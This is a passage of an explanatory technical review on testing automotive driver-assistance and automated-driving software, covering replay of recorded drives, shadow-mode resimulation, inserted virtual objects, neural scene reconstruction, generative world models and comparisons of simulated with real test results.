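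Porsche's engineers used Reactive-Replay daily for about two years. They could repeat a ten-day test campaign several times within a few hours, with different settings each time. Test campaigns commonly cover a distance equal to a tenth of Germany's road network, which totals about 626,000 km, and building a virtual model of that much road by hand would be an enormous task. Bach, Holzäpfel and colleagues also added automatic assessments of each software version. In *Reactive-Replay Approach for Verification and Validation of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2017), they report that the method substantially reduced test driving in early development.

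The method is fast partly because it replays signals from the vehicle's data bus and doesn't process any images. In *Framework for using real driving data in automotive feature development and validation*, Langner, Bach and colleagues used similar recordings for a function that predicts what the vehicle and driver will do. An office laptop replayed 160 km per minute, and they expect a workstation with 16 processor cores to replay 1,280. At that rate, the 300,000 km of the false-braking example would take about four hours instead of eight months on a single bench in real time. However, this function ran in open loop, and the researchers were still working on a closed-loop version. Signals from the data bus also contain only what the old camera and radar software detected, so they can't be used to test a new version of that software.

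### Running silently in customer cars

Engineers can also start a resimulation only where the software disagrees with the driver. Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation*, proposed running automated-driving software in shadow mode in customers' cars, as Li Auto did with its emergency brake, and then simulating what would have happened next. The method has four steps:

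1. The software combines the sensor data into a model of the surroundings. Because it works with a recording, it can use later measurements to improve earlier ones.
2. It looks at what the surrounding drivers did next to work out their intentions, such as a lane change.
3. It starts a simulation from the recorded scene, in which the automated car carries out its own decision and the other drivers react to it while pursuing those intentions.
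4. It checks the simulation for mistakes by the automated car. Engineers can use the results to improve the function and to estimate how far it has driven safely.

König developed the method further in his doctoral thesis with BMW, *Absicherung hochautomatisierten Fahrens durch passiven virtuellen Dauerlauftest* (2021). To make the simulated traffic more realistic, he trained models of how drivers change lanes and matched them to the vehicles around the car. He judged each simulation by a modified time to collision, the limits of comfort and vehicle dynamics, and the last moment the car could still brake. The method detected wrong decisions that would have led to critical situations if the function had controlled the car.

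The method can use a small part of the billions of kilometres that people drive every year, without putting anyone at risk. But the estimate of safely driven distance depends on the driver models. If the simulated drivers react faster than real ones, they will avoid collisions that the automated car would have caused, and if they react too slowly, the simulation will attribute to the car collisions that wouldn't have happened in real traffic.

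When the software and the driver act differently, the cause may be wrong information from the sensors rather than a bad decision by the software. *A Needle in a Haystack* describes an earlier silent-running concept with a separate step to correct for this. It first compares the paths of the driver and the software, then corrects the model of the surroundings before assessing the danger. The other road users still follow their recorded paths, so engineers have to remove some false collisions by hand.

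*A Needle in a Haystack* proposes replaying recorded traffic until the tested car's path differs from the original by more than a threshold, then having models control the other road users. The recordings come from drones or similar sources, which show where every road user came from and where they went. Engineers can also go back to a moment before the paths diverged and repeat the scene with, for example, more aggressive traffic. Because drones don't record what a car's own sensors would see, the simulation also needs sensor models.

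In *MixSim*, Suo (2023) criticises the self-driving industry's reliance on replay and proposes modelling each recorded road user so that it can react and testers can control it.

Simulating emergency braking requires these models only briefly. A car braking at 6 m/s² stops from 50 km/h in 2.3 seconds, so traffic ahead has little time to diverge from the recording. The car behind is usually the most important one to model. A lane-keeping or cruise-control function may drive for minutes, and over that time small errors in the simulated traffic can lead to a completely different situation.

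### Virtual objects in a real recording

Changing the ego vehicle's behaviour doesn't help if the recording contains no danger. Zofka, Kohlhaas and colleagues (2014) addressed this in *Semivirtual simulations for the evaluation of vision-based ADAS* by combining simulations with recordings from test drives. They tested a camera-based collision mitigation system on recordings of a German motorway. In their view, the combination gives more reliable ground truth than a real test drive, is more authentic than pure simulation, and is usable early in development.

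The use of augmented reality to evaluate computer vision goes back at least to a 2010 paper listed in Nilsson's thesis *On Performance Evaluation of Automotive Active Safety Systems*. A tester draws a virtual car or pedestrian into a real image and knows exactly where it is. Because the object to be detected is artificial while the road, the weather and most of the image are real, the test is better for checking false alarms from the background than detection of the inserted object, unless that object is very realistic.

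A related method, which Bach also attributes to Zofka and others, alters movements instead of images. It extracts the paths of real vehicles from laser-scanner recordings and shifts them until a harmless situation becomes dangerous. The vehicles still drive naturally, but extracting their paths takes a lot of manual work.

### What an inserted car has to match

An inserted object must have the right size and touch the road at the right place. If a camera is 1.2 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide and 40 metres away should appear 45 pixels wide, and its tyres should touch the road 30 pixels below the horizon. If the tester places the car 5 pixels too low, the distance calculated from the position of its tyres is about 34 metres, while the distance calculated from its width is still 40.

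Small errors between images matter even more, because software can estimate the time to collision from how fast an object grows in the image. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, the car in this example grows by about half a pixel between images at 30 images per second. If its outline jitters by a whole pixel, the car may seem to approach quickly in one image and move away in the next. Averaging over several images reduces the error but delays the reaction.

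Occluding an inserted object correctly requires knowing the distance to everything in the picture. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van must first be hidden by it, then appear gradually along its edge. If the depth data misplaces that edge, the pedestrian may become visible too early, which makes the braking function look better than it is.

The inserted object also needs the same lighting as the scene, including a shadow that falls in the right direction. Some detectors use the dark area under a car to help find it, so a car without that shadow may be harder to detect. At night, the ego vehicle's headlights should illuminate the inserted car, and the inserted car's own lights may dazzle the camera.

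An inserted object can look too clean even when it is lit correctly, because real images contain noise, motion blur and traces of compression that a rendered object lacks unless the tester adds them. A neural network might detect an inserted car only because of the unnatural edge around it, or miss the car because it doesn't resemble those in its training data. Testers can check for this by redrawing a real car from the recording in its original place and seeing whether the detections change. They can also paste in a harmless piece of road with the same kind of edge to see whether the system reacts to it.

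Inserting an object is harder when the car has several sensors. In the golf cart described at the beginning, the radar first finds an object and the camera then confirms it, so a pedestrian added only to the camera images would have no effect. In a laser-scanner recording, the tester has to add points on the surface of the inserted car and remove the points behind it, because a real car would have blocked those beams. If an object appears in one sensor's recording but is missing from another's, a missed activation is weak evidence of how the function would treat a real object.

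Inserting an obstacle creates the same problem as earlier braking, because the recording lacks the images needed once the vehicle departs from its recorded motion. If a tester places a stationary car in the ego vehicle's lane, the recorded ego vehicle drives through it because its driver had no reason to stop, and other recorded cars may do the same. The test can show when the function first brakes, but testing what happens afterwards requires images from positions the camera never occupied. Newer methods render these images from a reconstructed scene or produce them with generative image models, while a separate model controls how other road users react.

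### Adding rain and fog

Weather affects the whole image, but some parts more than others. In the standard model of fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. If 5 per cent of the contrast remains at 50 metres, a car 20 metres away keeps 30 per cent of its contrast. If the software wrongly estimates that the car is 30 metres away, the simulated fog leaves it only 17 per cent, which makes the camera test harder than intended.

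In *Framework for Varied Sensor Perception in Virtual Prototypes*, Mueller, Hospach and colleagues estimated each pixel's distance by comparing the two images from a stereo camera. They filled gaps with values from neighbouring pixels, which can blur the border between a near object and the background. Their software then drew rain streaks whose properties followed the statistics of real rain. It could also add fog, change the brightness or imitate another camera, using the conversion method tested on traffic signs in the previous section.

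To see whether the added rain was useful, they trained a program to recognise speed limit signs on one route and tested it on another:

| Test drive | Training images | Correct recognitions |
|---|---|---|
| Bright day | Original | 52 of 63 (82.5%) |
| Rainy day | Original | 43 of 96 (44.8%) |
| Rainy day | With added rain | 61 of 95 (64.2%) |

The improvement on a real rainy drive suggests that the added rain resembled real rain in some way that affected the program's performance. The evidence is limited because all the results come from one test route and the same sign may appear in several images. Mueller and his co-authors also didn't compare added rain with simpler changes, such as blur, which might have helped just as much.

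For testing, it would have been more informative to add artificial rain to the bright images and check whether the recognition rate fell from 82.5 to about 45 per cent. The bright and rainy drives followed the same route, so this comparison would have shown whether artificial rain can predict failures in real rain. Mueller and colleagues say that they still need to validate each effect for each application.

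Adding rain streaks to a recording of a dry drive also leaves out other effects of rain. Drivers usually slow down, tyres grip less, water on the road reflects headlights, and drops on the windscreen distort the view. The recorded car still brakes when it did in the dry, and the streaks give the simulator no information about how much longer the car needs to stop.

### Virtual obstacles for a real test car

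Engineers can avoid the mismatch that earlier braking causes in a recorded drive by adding virtual objects while a real car is driving. The car really slows down, so its camera always shows the road from the correct position. Hitting a virtual obstacle doesn't damage it or hurt anyone.

Kallweit, Prescher and Butenuth built such a system at the engineering company IAV and described it in *Vehicle-in-the-Loop* (2017). A computer tracks the test car and calculates the position of a virtual car or pedestrian relative to it. The computer sends this information as an object list to the emergency-braking function, which operates the real brakes. A tablet in the windscreen shows the virtual object on the road ahead, so the test driver can judge the car's reaction.

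Kallweit and his co-authors tested stationary, moving and braking cars and crossing pedestrians, at speeds of up to 80 km/h and at higher speeds that ordinary dummies couldn't withstand. The car was supposed to warn the driver, brake, close the windows and sunroof, and tighten the seat belts. Engineers could switch quickly between scenarios and needed little preparation. However, they point out that the object list bypasses the real sensors, so the tests cover only the braking software, the brakes and the tyres.

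At Chalmers, Bodduluri and Jagadeepan (2018) injected virtual objects into a real car to test its active safety functions (*Robotized Test Setup for Autonomous Driving*).

To include the camera's software in the test, engineers have to add the object to the live images. *Use of Artifical Intelligence and Image Segmentation for 3-Dimensional Modeling* describes a method that Weber, Weiß and colleagues are developing for this. They want to test lane-keeping functions with virtual lane markings of any width, including temporary markings, gaps and the styles of other countries. They also plan to add traffic signs, cyclists and vehicles.

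The main difficulty is finding the car's exact position and direction quickly enough. A control unit may register a fault if the image looks wrong, even when the error is small enough that someone playing an augmented-reality game on a phone would tolerate it. At 30 images per second, the computer has 33 milliseconds to locate the car, work out what hides the object, and draw it with the correct shadow. At 130 km/h, the car travels 1.2 metres during a delay of one image. Locating the car is harder on test tracks because they have fewer distinctive features for the software to track than a room does.

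Braking adds another error because the front of the car dips, which moves the horizon up in the image. With the camera 1.2 metres above the road, a tilt of half a degree can make a virtual car at 30 metres appear to be at about 25 metres if the software doesn't correct for it. The obstacle would then appear to jump closer just as the function starts to brake. Kallweit and his co-authors noticed a similar problem with their tablet display, which didn't yet follow the car's pitching precisely. In their system this affected only what the driver saw, since the braking function got its distances from the object list.

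A test with a moving car is harder to repeat exactly than one with a recording, and each run takes as long as the real drive. A test bench for complete vehicles makes the conditions easier to control. ATZ (2026), a trade journal for automotive engineers, reports on such a bench at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where researchers and the simulation company IPG Automotive tested the driver-assistance functions of a production car. They showed that bench tests of this kind are feasible, but the simulator has to supply more of what the car's sensors would detect on a real road.

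## Recorded drives rebuilt as editable scenes by neural networks

Learned reconstruction can supply the images that a recording lacks once the system under test departs from the recorded drive. A program fits a three-dimensional model of the scene to the recording, then renders what the camera would have seen from a different position, or with another car moved into the vehicle's path. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) used this method to turn ordinary recorded drives into collision scenarios modelled on Euro NCAP's tests. Several of the researchers work at Zenseact, whose emergency brake appeared in the sampling study, but here they tested software for automated driving.

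### Fitting a radiance field to a drive

A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a neural network that represents one particular scene. Its input is a point in space and a viewing direction, and its output is the colour and density at that point. Air has a density near zero and a car door a high one. To render a pixel, the program follows the line of sight from the camera through that pixel, queries the network at many points along the line and blends the results from front to back:

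pixel colour = Σ Tᵢ × αᵢ × cᵢ

At point i, cᵢ is the colour and αᵢ is the opacity, which the program calculates from the density. Tᵢ is the share of light that gets past all the points in front of point i. Suppose the line passes through haze with an opacity of 0.1, then a tinted window with an opacity of 0.8, then a solid wall. The haze contributes 10 per cent of the pixel's colour, the window 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent and the wall the remaining 18 per cent.

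An untrained network produces meaningless images, so a fitting program renders pixels from the recorded camera positions, compares them with the recorded images and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Ljungbergh and colleagues ran 100,000 such steps with NeuRAD, a radiance field designed for driving data. They used recordings from nuScenes, a public data set of 1,000 short drives. nuScenes gives the car's position only as seen from above, so they had to estimate its height and tilt during fitting.

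A car that moves during the recording would appear smeared if the network treated it as part of the background. NeuRAD therefore models each road user separately, in coordinates fixed to a three-dimensional box around it. To move a car, a tester moves its box, and the program renders the car in its new place. Because the model contains the distance to everything in the scene, a parked van correctly hides whatever is behind it, which was one of the hard parts of drawing objects into recorded images.

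The object in the box must be rigid. A pedestrian's legs move within it, so Ljungbergh and colleagues left pedestrians out. They also used only vehicles the camera had seen closely enough and from suitable angles, and relied on a vehicle's symmetry to fill in the side the camera had missed. The model generally stores colours as the camera recorded them, so a car moved from sunlight into shade may still look sunlit.

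### Staging a collision

For each scenario, they removed all moving road users and then put one of them back on a collision course. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed and steering, it hits this vehicle after about four seconds. There are three types of scenario:

- **Stationary:** a vehicle stands in the ego vehicle's lane, at any angle. Braking or steering can prevent the collision.
- **Frontal:** an oncoming vehicle has drifted into the lane. Braking only reduces the impact speed, so the car has to steer.
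- **Side:** a vehicle crosses from the side. The car can brake, or speed up and steer slightly to get past.

A shorter workshop paper, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues' *Neural Rendering for Safety-critical Autonomous Driving Simulation*, lists ten stationary, five frontal and five side scenarios, which they built from 14 drives. Each ran 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, direction and speed, which makes 2,000 runs. In every run, the simulator repeats four steps until the car crashes or the scenario ends:

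1. The renderer produces the images that the ego vehicle's cameras would record from its current position.
2. The driving software plans a path for the next three seconds.
3. A controller converts the path into steering and acceleration.
4. A vehicle model calculates the car's new position, speed and direction.

The other vehicle keeps to its path whatever the ego vehicle does, as in a real Euro NCAP test. The vehicle model leaves out delays, tyre friction and suspension, so the calculated impact speeds are approximate.

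A run scores 5 if the car avoids the collision. Otherwise, the score depends on how much the car reduced the impact:

score = 4 × (1 − impact speed ÷ impact speed without any reaction)

Both speeds are relative to the other vehicle. If two cars approach each other at the same speed and the ego vehicle brakes to a standstill, the impact speed halves and the run scores 2.

### Two planners and a simple braking rule

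Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD, two neural networks for automated driving that plan a path directly from surround-view camera images. Both can apply a correction that moves the planned path away from where the network predicts other road users will be. The original UniAD includes this correction, and Ljungbergh and colleagues added a similar one to VAD.

Both networks also produce a list of detected objects. For comparison, the team wrote a braking rule that uses only this list. It brakes when an object is less than two seconds ahead and no more than 2 metres to either side of the car's centre line. This rule is the closest thing in the study to driver assistance. The percentages show how many runs ended in a collision:

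| Driving software | Stationary | Frontal | Side | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD without correction | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 0.73 |
| VAD without correction | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 0.66 |
| UniAD with correction | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 1.84 |
| VAD with correction | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 2.75 |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 2.65 |
| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 2.67 |

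Without the correction, both planners usually drove into a stationary vehicle that was in their own object lists. The braking rule avoided it in over 90 per cent of runs with the same detections, so perception can't explain most of these crashes. The correction helped, but it ignored part of the ego vehicle's size, which led to glancing collisions. In some runs it pushed the path the wrong way, and the car accelerated into the other vehicle.

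The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. In the frontal scenarios, the braking rule with UniAD's detections crashed every time but scored 1.80, while VAD with correction avoided a quarter of the collisions and scored 1.44. The braking rule reduced the impact speed by 45 per cent on average, whereas the scores imply a reduction of only about 4 per cent when VAD crashed.

Every NeuroNCAP scenario contains a real danger, so the test can't reveal false activations. *BADAS-3.0* (2026) tests for them with 356 pairs of Euro NCAP scenarios in CARLA. Each pair has a dangerous scene and a copy without the hazard, and the software passes only if it avoids the collision in the first and produces no false activation in the second. With a reconstructed drive, a tester could use the original recording as the harmless copy.

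### Did the planners fail because of the images?

A planner might ignore a rendered car because it doesn't look like a real one. To check this, Ljungbergh and colleagues first ran both networks, UniAD and VAD, in open loop on the original drives, once with the recorded images and once with rendered copies. With the rendered copies, UniAD's detection score fell only from 0.490 to 0.489, while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. The average gap between the planned and driven paths, measured up to three seconds ahead, grew from 1.16 to 1.24 metres for UniAD and from 1.01 to 1.16 metres for VAD.

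No real images exist of the staged collisions, so the researchers tested these scenes by measuring how often the networks detected the vehicle in the way. They counted a detection as correct if it overlapped the vehicle or was within 2 metres of its centre. Between 5 and 25 metres, UniAD detected the stationary vehicle at least 97 per cent of the time. The weakest result at these distances was VAD's 64 per cent for crossing vehicles 15 to 25 metres away, partly because VAD only covers 15 metres to each side.

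These checks make it unlikely that the renderer caused most of the crashes, but they don't rule out an effect on the planners. The path-planning part of the network uses internal features of the images as well as detected objects, so an unnatural texture could affect the plan without affecting the detections. Only a comparison with real cars in the same situations could settle this, and the study doesn't include one.

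Other perception software can be much more sensitive to rendered images. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) tested three object detectors on 111 nuScenes drives rebuilt with NeuRAD. They left out night and heavy rain because no renderer of this kind could handle lens flare and spray. Even in the first and easiest test, which used viewpoints between recorded ones, the average precision of FCOS3D fell by more than half, while that of BEVFormer fell much less. Agreement between detections in real and rendered images also decreased with distance.

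Further training with some rendered images raised FCOS3D's precision on such images by 74 per cent, but made it slightly worse on real ones. This remedy is awkward for a manufacturer, which must either sell retrained software that performs slightly worse on the road or sell the original after testing a different program.

### What later tests found

Newer planners do better in NeuroNCAP. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports a frontal score of 2.38 for a driving model built on a video generator. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, measured collision rates of 28.0 per cent for the planner SparseDrive and 37.5 per cent for DiffusionDrive. As in 2024, the main weakness was failing to avoid vehicles that the planner had detected. DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9 per cent of its collisions.

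Seyam and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz then trained the planners on simulated dangerous scenes. For each planner, a search program looked for manoeuvres by another vehicle that would cause a collision, and a second program calculated how the ego vehicle could escape. The researchers discarded the 15 per cent of manoeuvres that left no escape. A video generator turned 50 of the remaining scenes into camera images for each planner. Training on these images and ordinary drives cut SparseDrive's collision rate to 12.2 per cent and DiffusionDrive's to 19.2 per cent.

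*CriticalScenes* (2026) also reports a lower collision rate for SparseDrive after improvement, down from 52.7 to 28.2 per cent. Its improved planner therefore crashed as often as the unimproved one in the other study. Because the starting rates for nominally the same planner differ by almost a factor of two, collision rates from different papers aren't a sound basis for ranking planners or training methods. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable. In *CriticalScenes*, the improved planner followed the recorded drivers' paths less closely than the original in open loop, but crashed about half as often in closed loop.

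### Gaussian splatting and the recorded path

Querying a neural network at many points for every pixel takes a lot of computation. Gaussian splatting, a faster method from 2023, represents the scene as many soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids, each with a position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. To render an image, the program projects the ellipsoids onto it, sorts them by distance and blends them with the formula used for radiance fields. Graphics processors can do this in real time. Fitting works much as it does for a radiance field, except that the program adjusts the ellipsoids directly. NuRec, a commercial simulator from NVIDIA, uses this method.

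Both methods produce worse images as the camera moves away from the recorded path, because more than one scene can match the recorded images. Suppose the model places a road sign 22 metres away instead of 20 and makes it 10 per cent too large. From the recorded position, the sign looks right. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves 1 metre to the side, the sign should shift by 50 pixels in the image, but it shifts by only 45. More views would correct the error, but a car usually passes each place once, in one direction, and its forward movement gives little information about the distance of objects almost straight ahead. Anything the camera never saw, such as the far side of a parked van, is missing from the model.

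In *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in NuRec. They grouped simulated drives by their average distance from the recorded path and compared the rendered video statistically with real video. Quality fell sharply as the distance increased. Typical faults were blur, ghost images, missing parts and floating shapes.

Emergency braking is easier to render than steering. A car that only brakes stays on the recorded line and reaches each place later, so the renderer mostly has to produce views from between recorded camera positions. Even with such views, FCOS3D lost more than half its precision. Steering takes the camera off the recorded line, so NeuroNCAP's frontal scenarios, where only steering can prevent the collision, are the hardest to render well.

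### Generating scenes that nobody recorded

A generative world model is a neural network that has learned from many hours of video how scenes look and change. It generates the next images from earlier ones and the tester's instructions, rather than rebuilding a particular place. It can therefore generate a plausible version of the side of a van that the cameras missed, or add a snowstorm.

Wayve, a London company that develops driving software, launched GAIA-3 in December 2025. Of the three models described here, only GAIA-3 has a stated role in driver assistance. Wayve intends its GAIA models for both assisted and automated driving (James, 2025, *Wayve launches GAIA-2 video-generative world model for synthetic data generation*). Its predecessor, GAIA-2, lets users specify the ego vehicle's motion, other road users, the surroundings and the road layout (*GAIA-2*, 2025). According to an unofficial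 summary by kvynlim, *World Models & End-to-End Approaches in Autonomous Driving*, GAIA-3 can also start from an existing drive and change the ego vehicle's path while keeping everything else the same.

GAIA-3 can also convert a scene to the cameras of a different vehicle. This could keep old recordings usable after a change of camera, but the model would have to invent whatever the old camera didn't capture. *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports Wayve's claim that simulated tests closely matched real driving in early studies, but gives no figures. Wayve also claims a fivefold reduction in rejected synthetic tests, which shows that the tests have become more usable but not that their results are correct.

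Waymo (2026) announced its World Model for its automated taxis in February. The model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates both camera images and laser scans. Engineers can control the car's driving and the layout of the road and traffic, and can change the weather or the whole scene with written instructions. A simulation can begin with a recorded drive and continue along a different route, or start from an ordinary dashcam video. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado and an elephant. Waymo says its model stays realistic on new routes where Gaussian splatting does not, but the announcement does not compare simulated and real test results.

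### OmniDreams in closed loop

NVIDIA's OmniDreams generates camera images for a simulator called AlpaSim. NVIDIA trained it on about 21,000 hours of driving in 15 countries. At each step, the driving software chooses a path and AlpaSim moves the vehicles. AlpaSim's new state is then drawn as a schematic picture for each camera, with lines for the lanes and a box for each road user. OmniDreams turns these pictures into realistic images, guided by a written description of the weather and light and by the images it has just generated. The first image, the map and the other road users' paths usually come from a recorded drive.

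The four-camera version of OmniDreams generates 16 images per camera at a time, covering 533 milliseconds of driving. The car's movement for that period must be set before the images are generated, so at 50 km/h the car travels 7.4 metres before a new decision can take effect. An emergency braking system that commands full braking 0.6 seconds before a collision could lose nearly all of that time. The single-camera version generates eight images at a time, which halves the delay.

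The images also become less realistic during a run. A measure of how much they differ from real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 between 15 and 20 seconds. Most emergency-braking scenarios end before then, but tests of lane keeping often take longer. A person can also drive in the simulation, as NVIDIA's project page shows, which is useful for driver assistance.

Basant and colleagues tested whether OmniDreams gives reliable results by running four versions of automated-driving software in 501 scenes, once with images from OmniDreams and once with images from NuRec. The four versions ranked in the same order in both simulators by their number of collisions and departures from the road. Basant and colleagues conclude that OmniDreams is a "faithful proxy of the real world" for such comparisons.

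The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it compares two NVIDIA simulators and includes no real test drives. Basant and colleagues argue that NuRec is a good substitute for reality near the recorded path, and they counted incidents only within 4 metres of it. That argument no longer holds farther from the path, and the main advantage of OmniDreams is that it can simulate driving there. Three of the four versions tested were the same software with four, two and one cameras, so their ranking was easy to predict. The fourth, a driving model that NVIDIA had developed from OmniDreams, came first in both simulators, so its lead doesn't depend on OmniDreams' images alone.

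### Who vouches for an invented image?

An engineer can now ask for a lorry facing the wrong way on a motorway and get images that look real. Testers can control these images as they would a simulation, but a recording is trustworthy because a real sensor produced it, and no real sensor produced these. Waabi, a company that develops automated driving, defines a simulator's realism by whether the system drives in it as it would on the road, regardless of how the images look. None of the evidence for GAIA-3, the Waymo World Model or OmniDreams comes close to showing this for rare dangers.

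Testers can check a reconstructed scene by holding back some of the recorded images and comparing them with rendered ones. They can check a generative model by letting it continue a recorded drive and comparing the result with what really happened. But these tests mostly cover ordinary scenes. To check a generated tornado this way, testers would need a recording of a tornado, and they have more need for the generator when such recordings are scarce.

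Even the ground truth is less certain than in an ordinary simulator, because the network may not render objects exactly as the boxes in OmniDreams specify. Basant and colleagues checked this by running detection software on generated images. A faster method of producing the final image lowered the detection score for vehicles from 0.400 to 0.376. They also trained a version that can animate unusual objects, such as a strange animal, without a box. Testers would have to work out the position of such an object from the images, as with a recording, because no box specifies it.

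Independent standards are still missing. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* finds that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging whether a world model is suitable for safety-critical use. The British government is funding DriveSafeSim, a project to develop a method for assessing how faithful such simulators are. According to Zenzic, the partners are Warwick Manufacturing Group, a university department, and Wayve. The university provides some independence, but Wayve is helping to develop a method that others may use to judge its own product.

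### When generator and driver learn from the same data

A generator and the system under test may fail on the same cases if they were trained on the same recordings. Suppose those recordings contain no overturned lorries. When a tester asks for one, the generator may produce something closer to an ordinary lorry, which the system recognises easily. The system then passes without having been tested on an overturned lorry. Sharing data can also make the generated streets, light and vehicles more like the system's training data than those its customers will encounter.

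Much of the research on NeuroNCAP has this problem. UniAD and VAD were trained on nuScenes, and the scenarios come from other drives in the same data set. Lindström and colleagues point out that the two groups of drives overlap geographically, so the usual tests greatly overestimate how well mapping software would do elsewhere. The video generator that Seyam and colleagues used to make training scenes was also trained only on nuScenes. They tested the improved planners with a different renderer, so the planners can't have succeeded just by adapting to the generator's style. But it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to other cities and cameras.

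GAIA-2 can generate images based partly on a driving model's internal features. If engineers then test the same driving model on those images, anything it failed to detect in the original scene may also be missing from the generated one.

When a planner and a scene generator learn from the same data, this weakens the evidence from a passed test more than from a failed one. UniAD and VAD drove into stationary vehicles on the kind of streets they had learned from, and there is little reason to expect them to do better on unfamiliar ones. A planner that avoids every collision on such streets may do so only because they are familiar. A manufacturer could reduce this doubt by testing with a generator trained on data from other companies' cars in other places, but the generator would also have to accurately reproduce the images from the manufacturer's own cameras.

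## Experiments that compare simulated and real test results

The reality gap is the difference between a simulated observation, behaviour or test result and its real counterpart. Lambertenghi and colleagues explain that it can mislead testers in two ways. It creates false confidence when failures that happen on the road don't appear in the simulator, and false alarms when failures appear in the simulator but don't happen on the road. Both terms describe errors in the test result, not errors by the car. For example, if a car brakes for a shadow in the simulator but not on the road, the result is a false alarm. If it brakes for the shadow only on the road, the simulator creates false confidence.

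False confidence is usually the more dangerous error, because the defect can reach customers. False alarms waste engineers' time and make them distrust the simulator. Jabłoński writes that many driver-assistance developers don't work on problems found with synthetic data, because poor data may have caused them, but some of those problems will be real.

To measure both errors, testers have to run the same scenarios in simulation and in reality. Suppose they do this with 1,000 scenarios:

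| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 30 | 20 |
| Passes in simulation | 10 | 940 |

The simulator and the track tests agreed in 97 per cent of scenarios, but the simulator missed 10 of the 40 real failures, and 20 of the 50 failures it reported were false alarms. Because failures were rare, a simulator that passed every run would still agree with the track 96 per cent of the time. Lambertenghi and his co-authors therefore want researchers to publish the full table of results and to separate routine scenarios from those near the limit between pass and fail.

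Near the limit of what a car can handle, repeating a real test doesn't always give the same result. If a car passes a track test nine times out of ten, two runs of that test will give different results 18 per cent of the time. Even an accurate simulator will therefore sometimes give a different result from the track, and a single pair of runs can't show whether the simulator is inaccurate.

### From similar images to the same verdict

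Few experiments compare verdicts directly. Most compare something earlier in the chain from image to braking:

| What agrees | Typical measures |
|---|---|
| Images | Differences between pixels, or between features that a neural network extracts |
| Detections | Share of road users found, overlap between detected and true outlines |
| Vehicle behaviour | Speed, distance and deceleration over time |
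| Verdict | Pass or fail, collision or no collision |

Similar images don't guarantee the same verdict. A common measure of similarity is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where a higher value means that two images are more alike:

ratio = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ mean squared difference between pixels)

Suppose a simulated image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels matches a real one exactly, except that it lacks a pedestrian who is 20 pixels wide, 50 pixels high and 60 brightness levels darker than the background. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio is 45.7 decibels. A second simulated image includes the pedestrian but is 10 levels too bright everywhere, and its ratio is only 28.1 decibels. The first image scores much higher, even though it gives an emergency braking system no pedestrian to brake for.

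*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) pairs real driving images with images from a virtual copy of the same place and uses this ratio and other measures of similarity. Image measures can't show whether detectors trained on real images respond to the generated ones in the same way, so the paper tests that separately.

A simulated test and a real one can give different verdicts even when the cars behave similarly. Suppose a real car approaches a stationary car at 40 km/h, brakes at 9 m/s² and stops half a metre short. In the simulation, a slightly unnatural texture delays detection by two images, or 0.07 seconds, so the simulated car starts braking 0.74 metres later and hits the target at about 7.5 km/h. The two speed curves are almost identical, but only the real car meets the requirement of UN Regulation No. 152.

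Simulated and real tests can also have the same result by chance, when errors in the simulation cancel out. If a simulated camera detects the target 0.1 seconds too early and the simulated brakes respond 0.1 seconds too late, the car stops in the right place. If engineers then correct only the brake model, the simulated car brakes too early and the test becomes easier to pass than the real one.

### A bicyclist by day, at night and in fog

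In *Validity Analysis of Simulation-based Testing concerning Free-space Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020), Reway, Drechsler and colleagues tested a neural network that marks the free part of the road in camera images, comparing its detections in a real scene with those in a virtual copy. They built a two-lane street in an indoor proving ground in Ingolstadt, with a dummy bicyclist in the test car's lane and a dummy car in the opposite lane. They lit the hall at 470 lux for day and 13 lux for night, and produced fog with a visibility of 20 metres for a third condition.

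They then rebuilt the street in the simulator CarMaker, with a virtual camera at the same position and angle as the real one. They used tall buildings in place of the hall's walls. To obtain ground truth for both versions, they marked the free area by hand in selected images, and software filled in the markings for the images in between.

The results are based on two rates, the share of free pixels that the network marked as free and the share of occupied pixels that it marked as occupied. The table lists how much the simulated rates differed from the real ones:

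| | Day | Night | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free pixels recognised | 5.9% | 8.6% | 335% |
| Occupied pixels recognised | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.6% |

Reway and his co-authors conclude that the simulation gave valid results by day and at night, but not in fog. Their example images cast some doubt on the day and night results. By day, the network recognised both the bicycle and its rider in the hall, but in the simulation it recognised only the bicycle and also reported a nonexistent vehicle on the kerb. At night, it detected the bicyclist in the hall but missed him in the simulation. A bicyclist covers so few pixels that missing him hardly changes either rate, but detecting him decides the result of an emergency-braking test. In that night scene, the simulation would have indicated a failure that didn't occur in the hall.

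The 335 per cent figure is hard to interpret. Reway and colleagues say they used the real result as the reference. If so, the simulated rate must have been more than four times the real one, because a lower rate can't differ by more than 100 per cent. But they explain the error by saying the network found no free road in some simulated images, which suggests that the simulated rate was the lower one. The two rates differ by a factor of 4.35 either way. The direction matters because a test in simulated fog tends to produce false alarms if the fog hides too much free road, and false confidence if it hides too little.

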